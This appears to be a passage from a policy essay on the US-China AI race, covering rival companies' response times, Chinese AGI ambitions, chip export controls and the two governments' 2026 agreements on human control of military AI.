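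Germany and Canada were among more than 20 countries that said on 21 September that tests of the most advanced models should be compulsory and that independent reviewers should examine them. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not join them. A government that refuses to impose a precaution is taking a risk with its own people. Trump has tied his refusal to the race, saying on the day of the Accord, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot". But his party often opposes regulation of industries that have no Chinese rival, so the race may be only part of his reason. Neither the United States nor China is known to have done anything with AI as dangerous as keeping bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board.

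### How quickly rivals respond

AI companies respond to one another within weeks. In December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released a new model less than two weeks later, whereas Germany needed almost three years to answer *Dreadnought*. The comparison is a little unfair, because updating software is much faster than building a battleship, and OpenAI had surely started on its new model before the code red. But Altman did change his company's priorities in response to a rival's release, which is what this yardstick measures.

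The evidence from capital spending is harder to interpret. All the large companies raised their planned spending in 2026, but they may have been responding to each other or to the same demand.

Countries react to each other more slowly and less consistently. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and spread American technology abroad. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, and compared it in urgency to the Manhattan Project, but it came with nothing close to that project's budget. In December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge US state laws on AI.

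In the same month he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. A country that believed its rival was close to a decisive advantage would be unlikely to sell it the chips needed to get there. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 remains the best chip that China can buy under licence.

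Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg's call in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Slowing a rival is also a form of racing, but the spending figures don't measure it. The United States did this in the nuclear race by keeping its designs secret.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Most of what the Chinese government has published on AI is about using it. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country's AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. In August the government issued its "AI Plus" plan, with targets for AI agents and devices that run AI to reach 70 per cent of their potential use by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets with models well behind the frontier. Xi has also complained of too much enthusiasm, asking in July 2025 whether every province really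 needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years. The government probably knows about these statements, and it has shown some signs of treating AI as a strategic secret. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. This evidence counts somewhat against Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not bent on racing to superintelligence.

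China's behaviour over chips fits either reading. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would want every chip it could get, while one that expected a long contest might accept weaker models for now so that Washington could not cut off its supply later. But Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad until the latest restrictions, so their orders may be a poor measure of how much computing power they wanted.

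The Chinese state seems to be competing hard for an AI-based economy and an independent chip industry, while some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI. The same could be said of the United States, except that American officials talk much more about winning. If Beijing does not share the belief that AI would give the winner a decisive advantage, contest theory implies a milder race between the two states than American speeches suggest. But Beijing could change its mind quickly, and Chinese companies' work on AGI would give it a good start.

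### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have talked about AI while competing over it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, teams from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive.

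At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and improve crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Such a channel could matter if, for example, a Chinese agency found an American AI agent in its computers and had to decide whether it was an attack or an accident.

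Trump played down the agreement a few days later. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading", he told reporters, and said the race would have no second place. Yet in most models of races, a leader with a comfortable margin is in the best position to slow down. His remark makes more sense if he thinks that any agreement would help China catch up.

In October the US and China were discussing whether the next summit could produce cooperation on AI, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting with little progress on chips. It quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI or export controls.

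Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own. This goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear promise. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the agreement more vaguely, as "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither account mentions inspections, so each government would have to trust what the other says its weapons do. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

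None of these agreements limits how much either country spends, how large a model it trains or how soon it releases one. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would come closer to limiting the pace of the race, because required tests take time. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

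Rivals can also make agreements about accidents and communications while racing intensely. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to stop adding missile launchers until 1972.
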